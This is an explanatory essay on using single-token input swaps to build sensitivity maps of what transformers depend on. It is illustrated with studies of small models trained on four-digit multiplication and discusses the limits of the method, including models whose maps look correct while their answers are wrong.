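# Changing One Input at a Time to Test What a Model Has Learned to Depend On: What Logit Attribution Shows and Where It Stops

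## What does changing one input and watching the output measure?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until its outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. One of the oldest ways to start is to change one part of the input, leave the rest alone, and measure how much the output changes. If the output changes, the network uses that part of the input somewhere in its calculation. The method only requires running the network twice, without looking inside it.

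### From tokens to an answer

The networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word or, in the arithmetic experiments below, a single digit. For each sequence, the transformer returns a raw score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry, rating that entry as the next token. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), the annotated source code of a library for inspecting transformers, includes an example in which a small model takes the words "Why did the chicken cross the" and returns 50,257 logits, one of which is for "road".

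A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits.

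The network produces its answer one token at a time. Given "12*34=", it computes logits for the next position. The program running it picks a token (usually the one with the highest logit), appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again. Producing 408 takes three rounds, one for each digit. Each answer digit therefore has its own set of logits, so an experimenter can test which digits of the question affect each one.

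### Filling one cell of a sensitivity map

An output depends on an input if changing that input changes the output for at least one setting of the other inputs. Take the last digit of x × y, where x and y are single digits. When y = 4, changing x from 3 to 7 changes the product from 12 to 28 and its last digit from 2 to 8, so the output depends on x. This is true even though the same change leaves the last digit at 5 when y = 5 (15 becomes 35), and no change to x has any effect when y = 0. The definition applies to both a task and a trained network, and their dependencies can differ. For example, correct multiplication may depend on a digit that has no effect on a badly trained network's output.

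To test a network for dependencies, the experimenter runs it on an ordinary input and records the logits. Then comes a single-input swap: one token gives way to another valid one, say a 3 to a 7, and everything else stays the same. The experimenter runs the network on this swapped input, records the logits again, and subtracts. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, who used the test to compare two transformers trained to multiply, write the result as

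$$\Delta_{t,k} = \text{logit}_{c_k}(\text{original}) - \text{logit}_{c_k}(\text{swapped})$$

where t is the position of the swapped token and c_k is the answer digit under examination. One subtraction describes one problem and one replacement, and as the case of y = 5 shows, one problem can be unrepresentative. So the experimenter repeats the procedure on many inputs (Bai and colleagues used 1,000 for each pair of t and k) and averages. The average fills one cell of a table with input positions along one side and output positions along the other. That table is a sensitivity map.

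As a small example, suppose an idealised network takes two digits, x and y, and outputs the last digit of x × y followed by a copy of y. At each position it gives the correct digit a logit of 5 and the other nine digits a logit of 0, which makes the correct digit about 94% probable. The experimenter tracks the logit of the digit that was correct before the swap, so each swap either lowers that logit by 5 or leaves it unchanged. There are 900 ways to swap x (ten starting values, nine replacements, ten values of y), and 730 of them change the last digit of the product. The average drop in the product digit's logit is therefore 5 × 730/900, or about 4.06, and by symmetry, swapping y gives the same average.

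| Swapped input | Last digit of x × y | Copy of y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 4.06 | 0 |
| y | 4.06 | 5 |

The zero is expected, since x has no bearing on a copy of y. The 4.06 is an average change in the logit, so it combines how often a swap matters with how much it matters when it does. A network whose logit fell by 4.06 on every swap would produce the same cell. The swap must have caused the difference between the two runs, because they differ in only one token and a network run twice on the same input returns the same logits (rounding aside). The average also depends heavily on which logit the experimenter tracks and which replacements they use.

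### Swapping, deleting and differentiating

An experimenter can also delete a token instead of swapping it, or mask it, which keeps its position but stops the network from using the token there. Deletion and masking compare a token with no token, whereas a swap compares it with another token. For example, if a network only counted the digits in a number, its output would change when a digit was deleted but not when it was swapped for another digit.

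Deleting a digit from an arithmetic problem also has effects unrelated to what is being tested. Removing the second digit of 8331 in 8331 × 5015 leaves 831, which moves the 8 from the thousands place to the hundreds place and breaks the four-digit format of the training data. If the output changes, it is hard to tell which of these changes caused it. Replacing that 3 with a 7 instead gives 8731 × 5015, another ordinary four-digit problem. Replacements are easy to find because nearly every string of digits is a valid number (a leading zero is the one awkward case). The new correct answer is also easy to calculate: the product goes from 41,779,965 to 43,785,965. Substitution is much harder in ordinary prose, where most random replacements produce nonsense and the rest can change the meaning in several ways at once.

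Gradients are the other main alternative. A network turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the output would change if those numbers changed by an infinitely small amount. One backward calculation gives the gradients for all the tokens, so they take little compute. But there is no digit between 3 and 4, and the gradient at 3 may not predict what happens when 3 is replaced with 7. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) made a related objection in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, that importance scores based on first derivatives rely on the overly strong assumption that the network's decision score is a linear combination of its input features. Swapping a token avoids this assumption by measuring how much the output changes for that particular replacement, but it requires an extra run.

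### Two meanings of "logit attribution"

Bai and colleagues call the swap test "logit attribution". In the TransformerLens documentation, the same phrase is a synonym for direct logit attribution, a different technique that leaves the input unchanged and splits a logit into contributions from the network's internal components.

Direct logit attribution works because each component of a transformer, such as an attention head (a unit that brings information from other positions in the sequence to the current one), adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The unembedding matrix then converts the final total into logits. This conversion is linear, so apart from a normalisation step, the logit for "road" is the sum of the contributions from each component. A component's contribution is the dot product of its output with the unembedding matrix's direction for "road". Todd,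 Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, applied the unembedding matrix to a single attention head in this way and found that the head raised the logit of whichever token it attended to more than 97% of the time, even when that token was the wrong answer.

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as $W_U a + W_U R(a)$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $a$ is an attention head's output and $R(a)$ is everything that later components compute from it. Direct logit attribution counts only the term $W_U a$, so it misses what later components do with the head's output. Janiak et al., in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove the output of earlier heads. An earlier head's contribution can therefore look substantial even though later parts of the network cancel it.

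An input swap can't produce that error, because the final logits already include every cancellation, but it doesn't show which component caused the change. From here on, "logit attribution" means the input-swap test, and "direct logit attribution" is always written in full.

### Where the method comes from

The study of how inputs drive a model's outputs is much older than neural networks. In *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) trace it back to Karl Pearson's correlation ratio of 1905 and Ronald Fisher's work on experimental design in the 1920s and 1930s, and say that military planning during the Second World War gave it a strong push. The simplest version in engineering is one-factor-at-a-time analysis, in which an engineer varies one input of a simulation, holds the others at baseline values, and records the result. The French research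 organisation CEA says this is a very simple way to estimate sensitivities or partial derivatives and takes little computation, but warns that it does not explore non-linear effects or the effects of several factors together. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) describes it as the most popular practice in the literature and presents a geometric proof of its inefficiency to try to persuade modellers to give it up.

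Some of this criticism is weaker against a sensitivity map. *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global*, by Tarantola and Saltelli, defines the engineer's version as keeping all the other inputs at one baseline or nominal value. An experimenter who averages over a thousand different multiplication problems uses a thousand different settings of those other inputs. But each comparison still changes only one token, so effects that appear only when two tokens change together remain a difficulty.

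Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, brought the approach to image recognition. To test whether a network was locating the object in a picture or just using the surroundings, they slid a grey square over the picture and recorded the probability the network gave to the correct label at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the same picture stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to the lettering on the car, but the final label was most sensitive to the wheel, so the strongest activity inside a network doesn't necessarily show which part of the input most affects its output.

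Li and colleagues erased one word at a time from film-review sentences and averaged the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label over all the test examples containing the word. The score for "greatest" was 9.5 in their most accurate network and 0.7 in the least accurate. Erasing a word sometimes improved the prediction. The network did better on the strongly positive review "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" without "bonehead", so its sensitivity to that word was making its prediction worse.

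Leave-one-out, the general name for removing one feature at a time, is still used as a yardstick for methods that need less computation. It needs one run per feature, which takes a lot of computation for long texts and large networks. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, until all of it has been assigned to the inputs. A toy example in the paper shows why the two can disagree. Suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and the propagation rule splits the score equally at every multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6, although the function is the same. Leave-one-out, which here means setting each number to zero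 in turn, gives 24 for all three inputs in either order because, like swapping inputs, it depends only on what goes into the network and what comes out.

You et al. then trained BERT, an older and fairly small transformer, to classify text, and correlated each method's scores with leave-one-out scores. On short film-review sentences, a variant of relevance propagation that sends nothing back through the attention weights reached a correlation of 0.52, while a newer variant that does send relevance through them reached 0.22. Integrated gradients, which accumulates slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one, had a correlation of −0.05. On longer reviews, the three correlations were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.00, respectively. A method that takes less compute than leave-one-out can therefore be a poor substitute for it, at least in BERT.

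How much that counts against the methods that need less computation depends on how far one trusts leave-one-out as the standard. A different measure removes words from least to most important, then in the reverse order, and compares the effects on the output. On the short sentences, the newer variant scored 0.83 by that measure and leave-one-out only 0.78. You et al. also concede that removing words by masking, as they do, may produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, a problem that swapping one valid digit for another mostly avoids.

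## What did the test show about transformers trained to multiply?

Bai and colleagues wanted to explain why transformers are so bad at multiplying long numbers. When they wrote, models as large as GPT-4 still got four-digit multiplications wrong, though they note in a footnote that some newer commercial models succeed, perhaps with the help of tools. Models that large are hard to analyze, so the researchers trained two very small transformers on the task. Only one learned it, and they first compared the two using the swap test. Interpreting the results requires knowing which digits of a multiplication problem should affect which digits of its answer.

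### Which operand digits affect which answer digits

Each digit's subscript is its position from the right, starting at zero. In 12 × 34, the first number has the digits $a_0 = 2$ and $a_1 = 1$, and the second has $b_0 = 4$ and $b_1 = 3$. The product, 408, has $c_0 = 8$, $c_1 = 0$ and $c_2 = 4$.

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and sorts the products into columns. Since $a_i$ stands for $a_i \times 10^i$ and $b_j$ stands for $b_j \times 10^j$, their product belongs in column $i + j$. The products in column $k$ add up to

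$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

Adding the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column to the right gives the column value, $\hat{c}_k$. Its last digit is the answer digit, and the rest moves on to the next column:

$$\hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \rfloor$$

Column 0 has no incoming carry. For 12 × 34 the columns come out like this:

| Column | Products | Sum | Carry in | Column value | Answer digit | Carry out |
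|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3, 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digit $a_i$ first appears in column $i$, where it multiplies $b_0$, and carries move only to higher columns. So $a_i$ can affect $c_k$ only if $k$ is at least $i$, and the same is true of $b_i$. Changing the 1 in 12 to a 2 gives 22 × 34 = 748, which still ends in 8.

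There is no such limit in the other direction. Changing the 2 in 12 to a 7 gives 17 × 34 = 578. The hundreds digit rises from 4 to 5, although $a_0$ has no product in column 2, because column 1 now passes on a carry of 2 instead of 1. (The units digit stays at 8, since 7 × 4 is 28.)

Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves sixteen products of single digits and gives an answer of up to eight digits. Counting from the right, columns 0 to 6 hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 products, and column 7 holds only a carry. Because each carry depends on everything to its right, the answer digit $c_3$ depends on ten of the sixteen products, and $c_6$ and $c_7$ depend on all of them. In an extreme case, changing one input digit changes every digit of the answer. For example, 3162 × 3162 is 09,998,244 (with a leading zero to make eight digits), and 3162 × 3163 is 10,001,406.

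A sensitivity map for this task has 64 cells, one for each pairing of the eight operand digits with the eight answer digits. Twelve should be zero by the rule that $k$ must be at least $i$. The other 52 are real dependencies, but they vary widely in strength. Replacing $a_0$ changes the product by the difference between the old and new digits times the whole second number, which for random four-digit numbers averages about 20,000. That changes the correct $c_4$, the ten-thousands digit, in roughly 85% of swaps, $c_5$ in about 20%, $c_6$ in 2% and $c_7$ in 0.2%. The same pattern starts one column later for each successive digit up to $a_3$. A correct map should therefore have a slanted band of strong cells for each of the two numbers, fading towards the highest answer digits, so an almost blank cell for $a_0$ and $c_7$ would not indicate a fault.

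### Two models with the same architecture

Both transformers had two layers and four attention heads, the smallest design in which Bai and colleagues found that one training method worked while the ordinary one failed. They trained both models from scratch so that earlier training could not affect the comparison. The training set held 80,800 problems, about a tenth of one percent of the 81 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers, so neither model could do well by memorising answers. All the numbers were written units digit first, so the models produced $c_0$ first and carries moved in the same direction as the writing.

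The researchers trained the standard model on only problems and final answers. They trained the second model with implicit chain-of-thought (ICoT), a method in which the examples at first include written working. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 (12 × 4), then 360 (12 × 30), then the running sum, 408. After each pass through the training set, the researchers deleted another eight tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. From then on, the ICoT model had to produce the answer directly from the problem, as the standard model did.

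The ICoT model got all 1,000 test problems completely right. The standard model levelled off at about 1% of answers completely right after 13 passes through the data and was no better after 60, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. A larger standard model, with twelve layers and eight heads, got 1% of whole answers and 80% of digits right.

The two small models have the same architecture, so the difference must come from the training. *Why Can’t Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, the UChicago Data Science Institute's account of the study for general readers, wrongly attributes the failure to an architecture that can't store and retrieve intermediate information. The ICoT model stores and retrieves this information with the same two layers.

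Ordinary training doesn't always fail this badly. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. They give it as evidence that scale doesn't help, since that model also stopped improving, but 95% is far higher than 1%. The comparison is best taken as a finding about one training recipe with fairly small models and a modest amount of data.

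### What the two maps looked like

Bai and colleagues ran the swap test on both models and drew a sensitivity map for each. A positive cell means that swapping the operand digit lowered the answer digit's logit on average. In the ICoT model's map, the strong cells formed the slanted band that the task calls for, which the researchers compare to a parallelogram. The middle digits of this model's answer responded to operand digits early in the problem, but those links were missing from the standard model's map. The researchers infer that the ICoT model "has indeed learned the correct long-range dependencies" and that the standard model has not. They support this with probes of the models' internal states and an analysis of their attention patterns, but the maps come only from inputs and outputs.

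An exact-match accuracy of 1% shows that a model fails but not where, and a map narrows the failure down to particular pairs of digits. A strong cell does not by itself show that the model uses the digit correctly, but this matters much less for the ICoT model, which had a perfect test score, than it would for a model that makes mistakes.

The study still seems to be a preprint. Andrew Lee, its last author, lists it as "Preprint 2025" on a publications page that already includes his 2026 conference papers.

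### Which answer digits the standard model learned

Bai and colleagues also tracked the training loss for each answer digit separately. The loss is high when a model gives the correct digit a low probability. The standard model learned $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ first, and $c_2$ later. It never learned $c_3$, $c_4$, $c_5$ or $c_6$, and the loss on those four digits stayed high.

It makes sense that $c_0$ and $c_1$ come early, since they need only one and three digit products respectively. The early success on $c_7$ is more surprising, because $c_7$ depends on all sixteen. But most of those products affect $c_7$ so weakly that a model can ignore them with little loss of accuracy. For example, if a model uses only the 83 and the 50 in 8331 × 5015, the product must lie between 8300 × 5000 = 41,500,000 and 8399 × 5099 = 42,826,501, so a rough estimate is enough to show that $c_7$ is 4. The middle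 digits are harder because a rough estimate is not precise enough to determine them, and they depend on more than two or three products. How hard an answer digit is to learn therefore depends less on how many inputs affect it than on how many of them a model has to get exactly right.

Other transformers show the same pattern. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports that two much larger pretrained models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, were over 95% accurate on the first and last answer digits but fell to about 10% in the middle, with the clearest drop on longer multiplications. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on four-digit multiplication with the numbers written in the usual order, so that $c_7$ came first. Their successful models still learned $c_0$ and $c_7$ first, then $c_1$ and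 $c_6$, then $c_2$ and $c_5$, and finally the middle pair. Since reversing the digit order didn't change the overall pattern, the middle digits are probably hard more because of the arithmetic than because of their place in the sequence.

### How much is missing?

The standard model's 81% digit accuracy is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply lacks the dependencies for the middle digits. If the 81% is an average over the eight answer digits, and the four learned digits are always right, the model gets an average of 6.48 digits right per problem, including 2.48 of the other four. That is 62% accuracy on those four digits, compared with about 10% for random guessing. A model that scores 62% must be getting a good deal of information about those digits from the operands.

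Some of this can come from rough estimates of size. In the example above, the leading digits narrow $c_6$ down to 1 or 2, so a model could often get it right without using the other half of the problem. Estimating size doesn't work for $c_3$, because all eight operand digits take part in column 3. Replacing $a_0$ alone changes the correct $c_3$ in about nine swaps out of ten, so a model that didn't use $a_0$ would seldom get $c_3$ right except by luck. If the average really is 62%, either $c_5$ and $c_6$ account for most of it, or the standard model has learned more of the dependencies than its map suggests.

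However, the 62% is hard to reconcile with the 1% exact-match accuracy. If each of the four digits were right 62% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer would be right in 0.62⁴, or about 15%, of problems. Uneven accuracy across the digits doesn't explain the difference. Even if two digits were always right, a third were right 38% of the time and the last were at the guessing level of 10%, the whole answer would still be right in 3.8% of problems. It would be a strange coincidence if the errors were spread so that nearly every problem had at least one.

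A more mundane explanation is that the 81% average includes the seven fixed separator symbols between the problem and the answer, which a model can learn to predict perfectly after very little training. In that case, the four middle digits would average only about 29% accuracy. If their errors were independent, exact-match accuracy would be 0.7%, close to the reported figure. This is a guess, and confirming it would require separate accuracies for each digit.

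Either way, the estimate stays well above 10%. "Missing" should therefore mean that the standard model lacks some of the dependencies it needs for the middle digits, or that they are too weak, not that these digits are cut off from the problem. Bai and colleagues' narrower wording, about links between the earlier tokens and the middle ones, fits this reading better than the broader claim that the model lacks long-range dependencies.

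### Is "long-range" a property of multiplication?

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) disputes the usual "long-range" diagnosis, arguing that multiplication has no built-in range. The distance between an input and an output depends on how the researcher lays out the data and on what kind of network processes it, a combination Wei calls a "computational spacetime". A difficulty counts as a mirage if it disappears under another combination that also allows simpler rules and better generalisation to new problems. Wei requires these improvements because any computation can in principle run on a machine whose cells interact only with their neighbours, though often extremely inefficiently.

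To show that multiplication passes this test, Wei writes the two numbers in binary and puts the product $a_i b_j$ in row $i$, column $j$ of a grid, with empty rows below for carries. Wei then applies the same rule repeatedly. Every value outside the first column moves down one row and left one column, which lines the products up for addition. Each cell in the first column keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row.

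For example, 3 × 3 is 11 × 11 in binary. Both columns of the grid start as 1, 1, 0, 0 from top to bottom. After one step the first column is 1, 2, 1, 0, because the second column has moved into it. After two steps it is 1, 0, 2, 0, and after three it is 1, 0, 0, 1. The top row is the units place, so the result is 1 + 8 = 9. No step uses information from beyond a cell's immediate neighbours.

Wei trained a neural cellular automaton to carry out single steps of this procedure. The automaton is a small network, with 321 parameters, that applies one learned local rule across a whole grid. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it multiplied every tested pair correctly at lengths up to 4,096 bits (with 50 random pairs at each length above 16 bits). Five other networks, including three transformers, learned the single step perfectly from the same grid, but failed when they had to apply it repeatedly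 to numbers longer than those in training.

This is an impressive demonstration, but not a like-for-like comparison with the standard model. Wei's grid already contains all the digit products, so the network only has to learn to align, add and carry. Its training also supplies the correct next step from every intermediate state, whereas the standard model's training supplied only final answers. The experiments cover only binary numbers. Wei acknowledges this and argues that decimal carries would need a more elaborate encoding but would still be local.

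The argument about range doesn't depend on the automaton, though. Wei accepts that $c_k$ depends on all the products $a_i b_j$ with $i + j \leq k$, as Bai and colleagues say. In the 3 × 3 example, the 1 in the last row of the answer still depends on the lowest bits of both numbers, but their influence takes several steps to get there. Wei compares this to sunlight, which is an effect of the sun but takes eight minutes to reach the Earth, so it involves no action at a distance.

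"Long-range dependency" can refer to which inputs affect an output or to how far away those inputs lie. The distance depends on the layout and the network, and the swap test doesn't measure it. The test measures only which inputs affect an output, which multiplication determines regardless of how the digits are arranged. Shuffling the order of the operand digits in the input would rearrange the rows of a correct sensitivity map, but every cell would keep its value.

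Bai and colleagues' results suggest that distance isn't why the standard model fails. In their format, $a_0$ comes as many tokens before $c_0$ as $a_3$ does before $c_3$, yet the standard model learns $c_0$ and fails on $c_3$. Attention can also reach any earlier token in a single step, and Wei finds it absurd to blame distance for the failure of a mechanism that exists to overcome it. Better training can also overcome the failure. According to Wei, earlier researchers raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% without any grid, by combining measures such as reversing the order of the answer, adding layers and balancing the training data.

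The experiment by Satariyan and colleagues also suggests that distance is not the main obstacle. They put a space token between adjacent digits, which nearly doubles the distances in the sequence, yet the best exact-match accuracy rose from 1% to 89%. Two further runs with spaces reached 80% and 78%. They tentatively suggest that each space gives the model a place to work out the next digit without also having to represent the previous one. The cause of the improvement is still uncertain, because they trained the version without spaces only once and the spaces also give the model extra positions to compute in.

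## Can a model respond to the right inputs and still compute the wrong answer?

Bai and colleagues took the ICoT model's map as a sign that it had learned the correct dependencies. But a cell shows only how much an output changed, not whether the change was correct, so a model could have strong cells wherever multiplication requires a dependency and still get every problem wrong. Wei's objection is different because it doesn't challenge the test itself.

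### A perfect map with no right answers

A model could work out every answer digit correctly and then add 1 to it, with 9 becoming 0. It would answer 12 × 34 with 519 instead of 408. Changing the 12 to 17 would change the right answer to 578 and the model's answer to 689. In both answers, the hundreds and tens digits change and the units digit stays the same.

If the correct digit is $c$ before a swap and $c'$ after it, the model outputs $(c+1) \bmod 10$ and then $(c'+1) \bmod 10$. These outputs differ exactly when $c$ and $c'$ differ, so the model's output changes on the same swaps as the correct digit. But every output is wrong, because adding 1 modulo 10 changes every digit. There are 1,334,961 ways to relabel the ten digits that map no digit to itself, and each turns a perfect multiplier into a model that scores zero and has the same dependencies.

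That proof covers changes in the predicted digit, but whether the logits also match depends on which logit the experimenter tracks. The idealised network from earlier gave the last digit of x × y a logit of 5 and every other digit 0, which produced a cell of 4.06. A relabelled version gives the logit of 5 to the next digit up. If the experimenter tracks the digit the network originally predicted, its logit falls by 5 on the same 730 of the 900 swaps, and the cell is again 4.06. If the experimenter tracks the correct digit, its logit starts at 0 and rises to 5 on the 40 swaps that lower the correct answer by one (counting 9 as one below 0). The cell is then −0.22, so the experimenter could detect the relabelling.

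Tracking the correct digit's logit can miss the error, though. Suppose the network gives the correct digit its usual logit of 5 and the next digit up a logit of 6. It still picks the wrong digit every time, but the correct digit's logit now falls by 5 on most swaps, as it does in the network that is always right.

| Network | Accuracy | Cell, tracking the predicted digit | Cell, tracking the correct digit |
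|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 4.06 | 4.06 |
| Relabelled | 0% | 4.06 | −0.22 |
| Relabelled, correct digit a close second | 0% | 4.64 | 3.79 |

Bai and colleagues write that they measure "the logits of the model's predictions", but their formula labels the logit with the answer digit $c_k$. The ICoT model predicted the correct digits, so both descriptions refer to the same logit. The standard model often got the middle digits wrong, and in those cases the descriptions refer to different logits.

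The relabelled model has the right dependencies, and one could fairly argue that it has learned everything about multiplication except a trivial last step. But having the right dependencies doesn't mean it has learned to multiply. Other wrong rules are harder to excuse in this way, because no relabelling of their outputs would correct them.

### Wrong rules that use every input

Suppose a model should give the last digit of $a + b$ but computes the last digit of $a - b$ instead. For 7 and 3, the right answer is 0 and the model gives 4. Changing either digit always changes the last digit of both the sum and the difference, so a map of changed predictions is the same for both rules, with every cell at its maximum. But the two rules give the same answer only when $2b$ is a multiple of 10, so the model is right only when $b$ is 0 or 5, which is 20% of inputs.

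Here, the model's output alone isn't enough to recover the right answer. Both 7 − 3 and 8 − 4 give 4, but the sums 7 + 3 and 8 + 4 end in 0 and 2. Changing $b$ from 3 to 4 raises the sum by one and lowers the difference by one, but a map that counts changes doesn't record their direction.

In multiplication, the natural example is a model that forgets to carry. The correct tens digit is

$$c_1 = \left(a_0 b_1 + a_1 b_0 + \lfloor a_0 b_0 / 10 \rfloor\right) \bmod 10$$

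and the faulty model leaves out the last term. For 17 × 34 it adds 7 × 3 and 1 × 4, gets 25, and answers 5. The 2 carried from 7 × 4 = 28 should have made that 27, and the digit 7. The model is right only when $a_0 b_0$ is below 10, so that there is nothing to carry, and that is true of 42 of the 100 possible digit pairs.

The faulty formula still uses all four digits, so all four have strong cells. On random four-digit problems, replacing $a_1$ changes the model's tens digit in 81% of swaps, as often as it changes the correct one. Replacing $a_0$ changes the model's digit in 81% of swaps and the correct digit in 89%, because $a_0$ also affects the carry that the formula omits. The model is wrong 58% of the time, and that small difference is the only sign of the error in such a map.

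A model partway through training could plausibly drop carries. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition and sorted the training data by what each calculation required. The loss fell sooner when the model only had to add two digits than when it also had to use an incoming carry, and it was noisiest when the model had to use a carry and pass another one on. The loss curves for the first two cases had similar shapes, so the stage where the model adds digits correctly but mishandles carries may be short.

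Large commercial models make related mistakes. For the Google study *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two faults accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted a few places sideways. The other is the close carry error, in which the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10, as in answering 11 + 19 with 20.

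Both faults use digits from both numbers, but they would look different on a sensitivity map. A model that always shifted one number by a place would compute 555555 + 123456 as 5555550 + 123456. Each digit of the shifted number would affect the wrong columns, so its band of strong cells would sit one place away from where it should be. Close carry errors would leave the band where it was. Bie and colleagues found these errors largely consistent with a fixed, independent chance of failure at each close carry. A model that usually carries correctly but sometimes slips would have a map almost identical to a correct model's. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carry errors, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

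*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small language models on 16,991 multiplication problems, from one digit times one digit up to three digits times four. Qwen3.5-2B solved 56.4% of them. It got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 92.7% of those had the same parity as the correct digit (both even or both odd). Chance would give 44.4%, since four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. Its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%.

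If an output has the right parity, it must change whenever a swap changes the correct digit from even to odd or from odd to even. A model like this one therefore responds to many of the swaps that matter, even on problems where it gets the digit wrong both before and after the swap. (The $a - b$ model has the same property, since $a - b$ and $a + b$ are always both even or both odd.) The parity pattern was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, although that model solved more of the problems, and it was absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, most errors were off by one, which changes the parity.

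### When accuracy answers the criticism

Each of these examples fails an ordinary accuracy test, which points to the best reply to the criticism. If a model answers both the original problem and the swapped one correctly, the change in its answer is correct by definition.

A swapped problem is itself a random four-digit multiplication problem (leading zeros aside), so the ICoT model's perfect test score is evidence about both the original and swapped problems. With 95% confidence, a model with no failures in 1,000 trials has an error rate below about 0.3%, so it should get both problems right in at least 99.4% of swaps. The ICoT model's correct dependence on the operand digits in four-digit multiplication therefore follows from its accuracy, and the map illustrates it. A calculator is enough to list the swaps that change the model's answers. The experiment adds the size of the logit changes,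 which arithmetic alone doesn't determine.

As a model's accuracy falls, the share of swaps it must get right falls quickly. If a model is right on a share $\alpha$ of problems, it can be wrong on the original in at most $1 - \alpha$ of swaps and wrong on the swapped problem in at most another $1 - \alpha$, so it must be right on both in at least $2\alpha - 1$ of them. At 90% accuracy, it must respond correctly to at least 80% of swaps, and at 50% accuracy no correct responses are guaranteed. The earlier estimates for the standard model's middle digits were 62% and 29%, depending on how one reads the reported digit accuracy. An accuracy of 62% guarantees correct responses to at least 24% of swaps, and 29% guarantees none.

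So the criticism matters for models that are partly right, including the standard model. A strong cell for a digit that model hasn't learned could come from a rough estimate of the product's size, a rule that omits a carry, or something with no simple description. The criticism matters even more for tasks where nobody can check the answers widely, because there is no accuracy figure to use instead.

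### What an empty cell proves

Bai and colleagues base their case against the standard model on the cells missing from its map, where the test provides stronger evidence. If a swap changes the correct answer but not the model's output, the model must be wrong on at least one of the two problems, since one output can't match two different answers. We don't need to know anything else about the model to conclude this.

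The argument also gives a minimum error rate. Replacing $a_0$ changes the correct $c_3$ in about 90% of swaps. A model whose $c_3$ never responded to $a_0$ would give the same $c_3$ for both problems in each of those pairs, and at least one would be wrong, so it would get $c_3$ wrong on at least about 45% of problems. Strong cells don't set a minimum or maximum for accuracy, as the relabelled multiplier shows.

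A cell showing no effect is hard to tell from one showing a weak effect. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) examines language models that add numbers starting from the highest digit, and finds that they do well when the next column alone settles the carry and poorly when it doesn't. In 147 + 255, the tens column adds up to 9, which suggests no carry, but the units push it to 10. The hundreds digit is therefore 4, but a model that used only the next column to predict the carry would write 3. That model's hundreds digit would not depend on the units, whereas a correct adder's would depend on them slightly. In random three-digit additions, replacing a units digit changes the correct hundreds digit in 3.7% of swaps. Over 1,000 random problems, the correct adder's hundreds digit would be expected to change about 37 times and the faulty one's never. A count would show this difference clearly, but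 it is easy to miss on a colour scale that also has to show cells near 90%.

### Large responses to wording

Most uses of language models have no formula for the right answer, but in some cases a change to the input clearly should not change the answer. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) compares two logically equivalent versions of a choice between options A and B, with 1,640 responses to each. Models chose B in 4.3% of responses to one version and 68.8% of responses to the other. By the standards of a swap test, the models depend very strongly on the framing, which should have had no effect.

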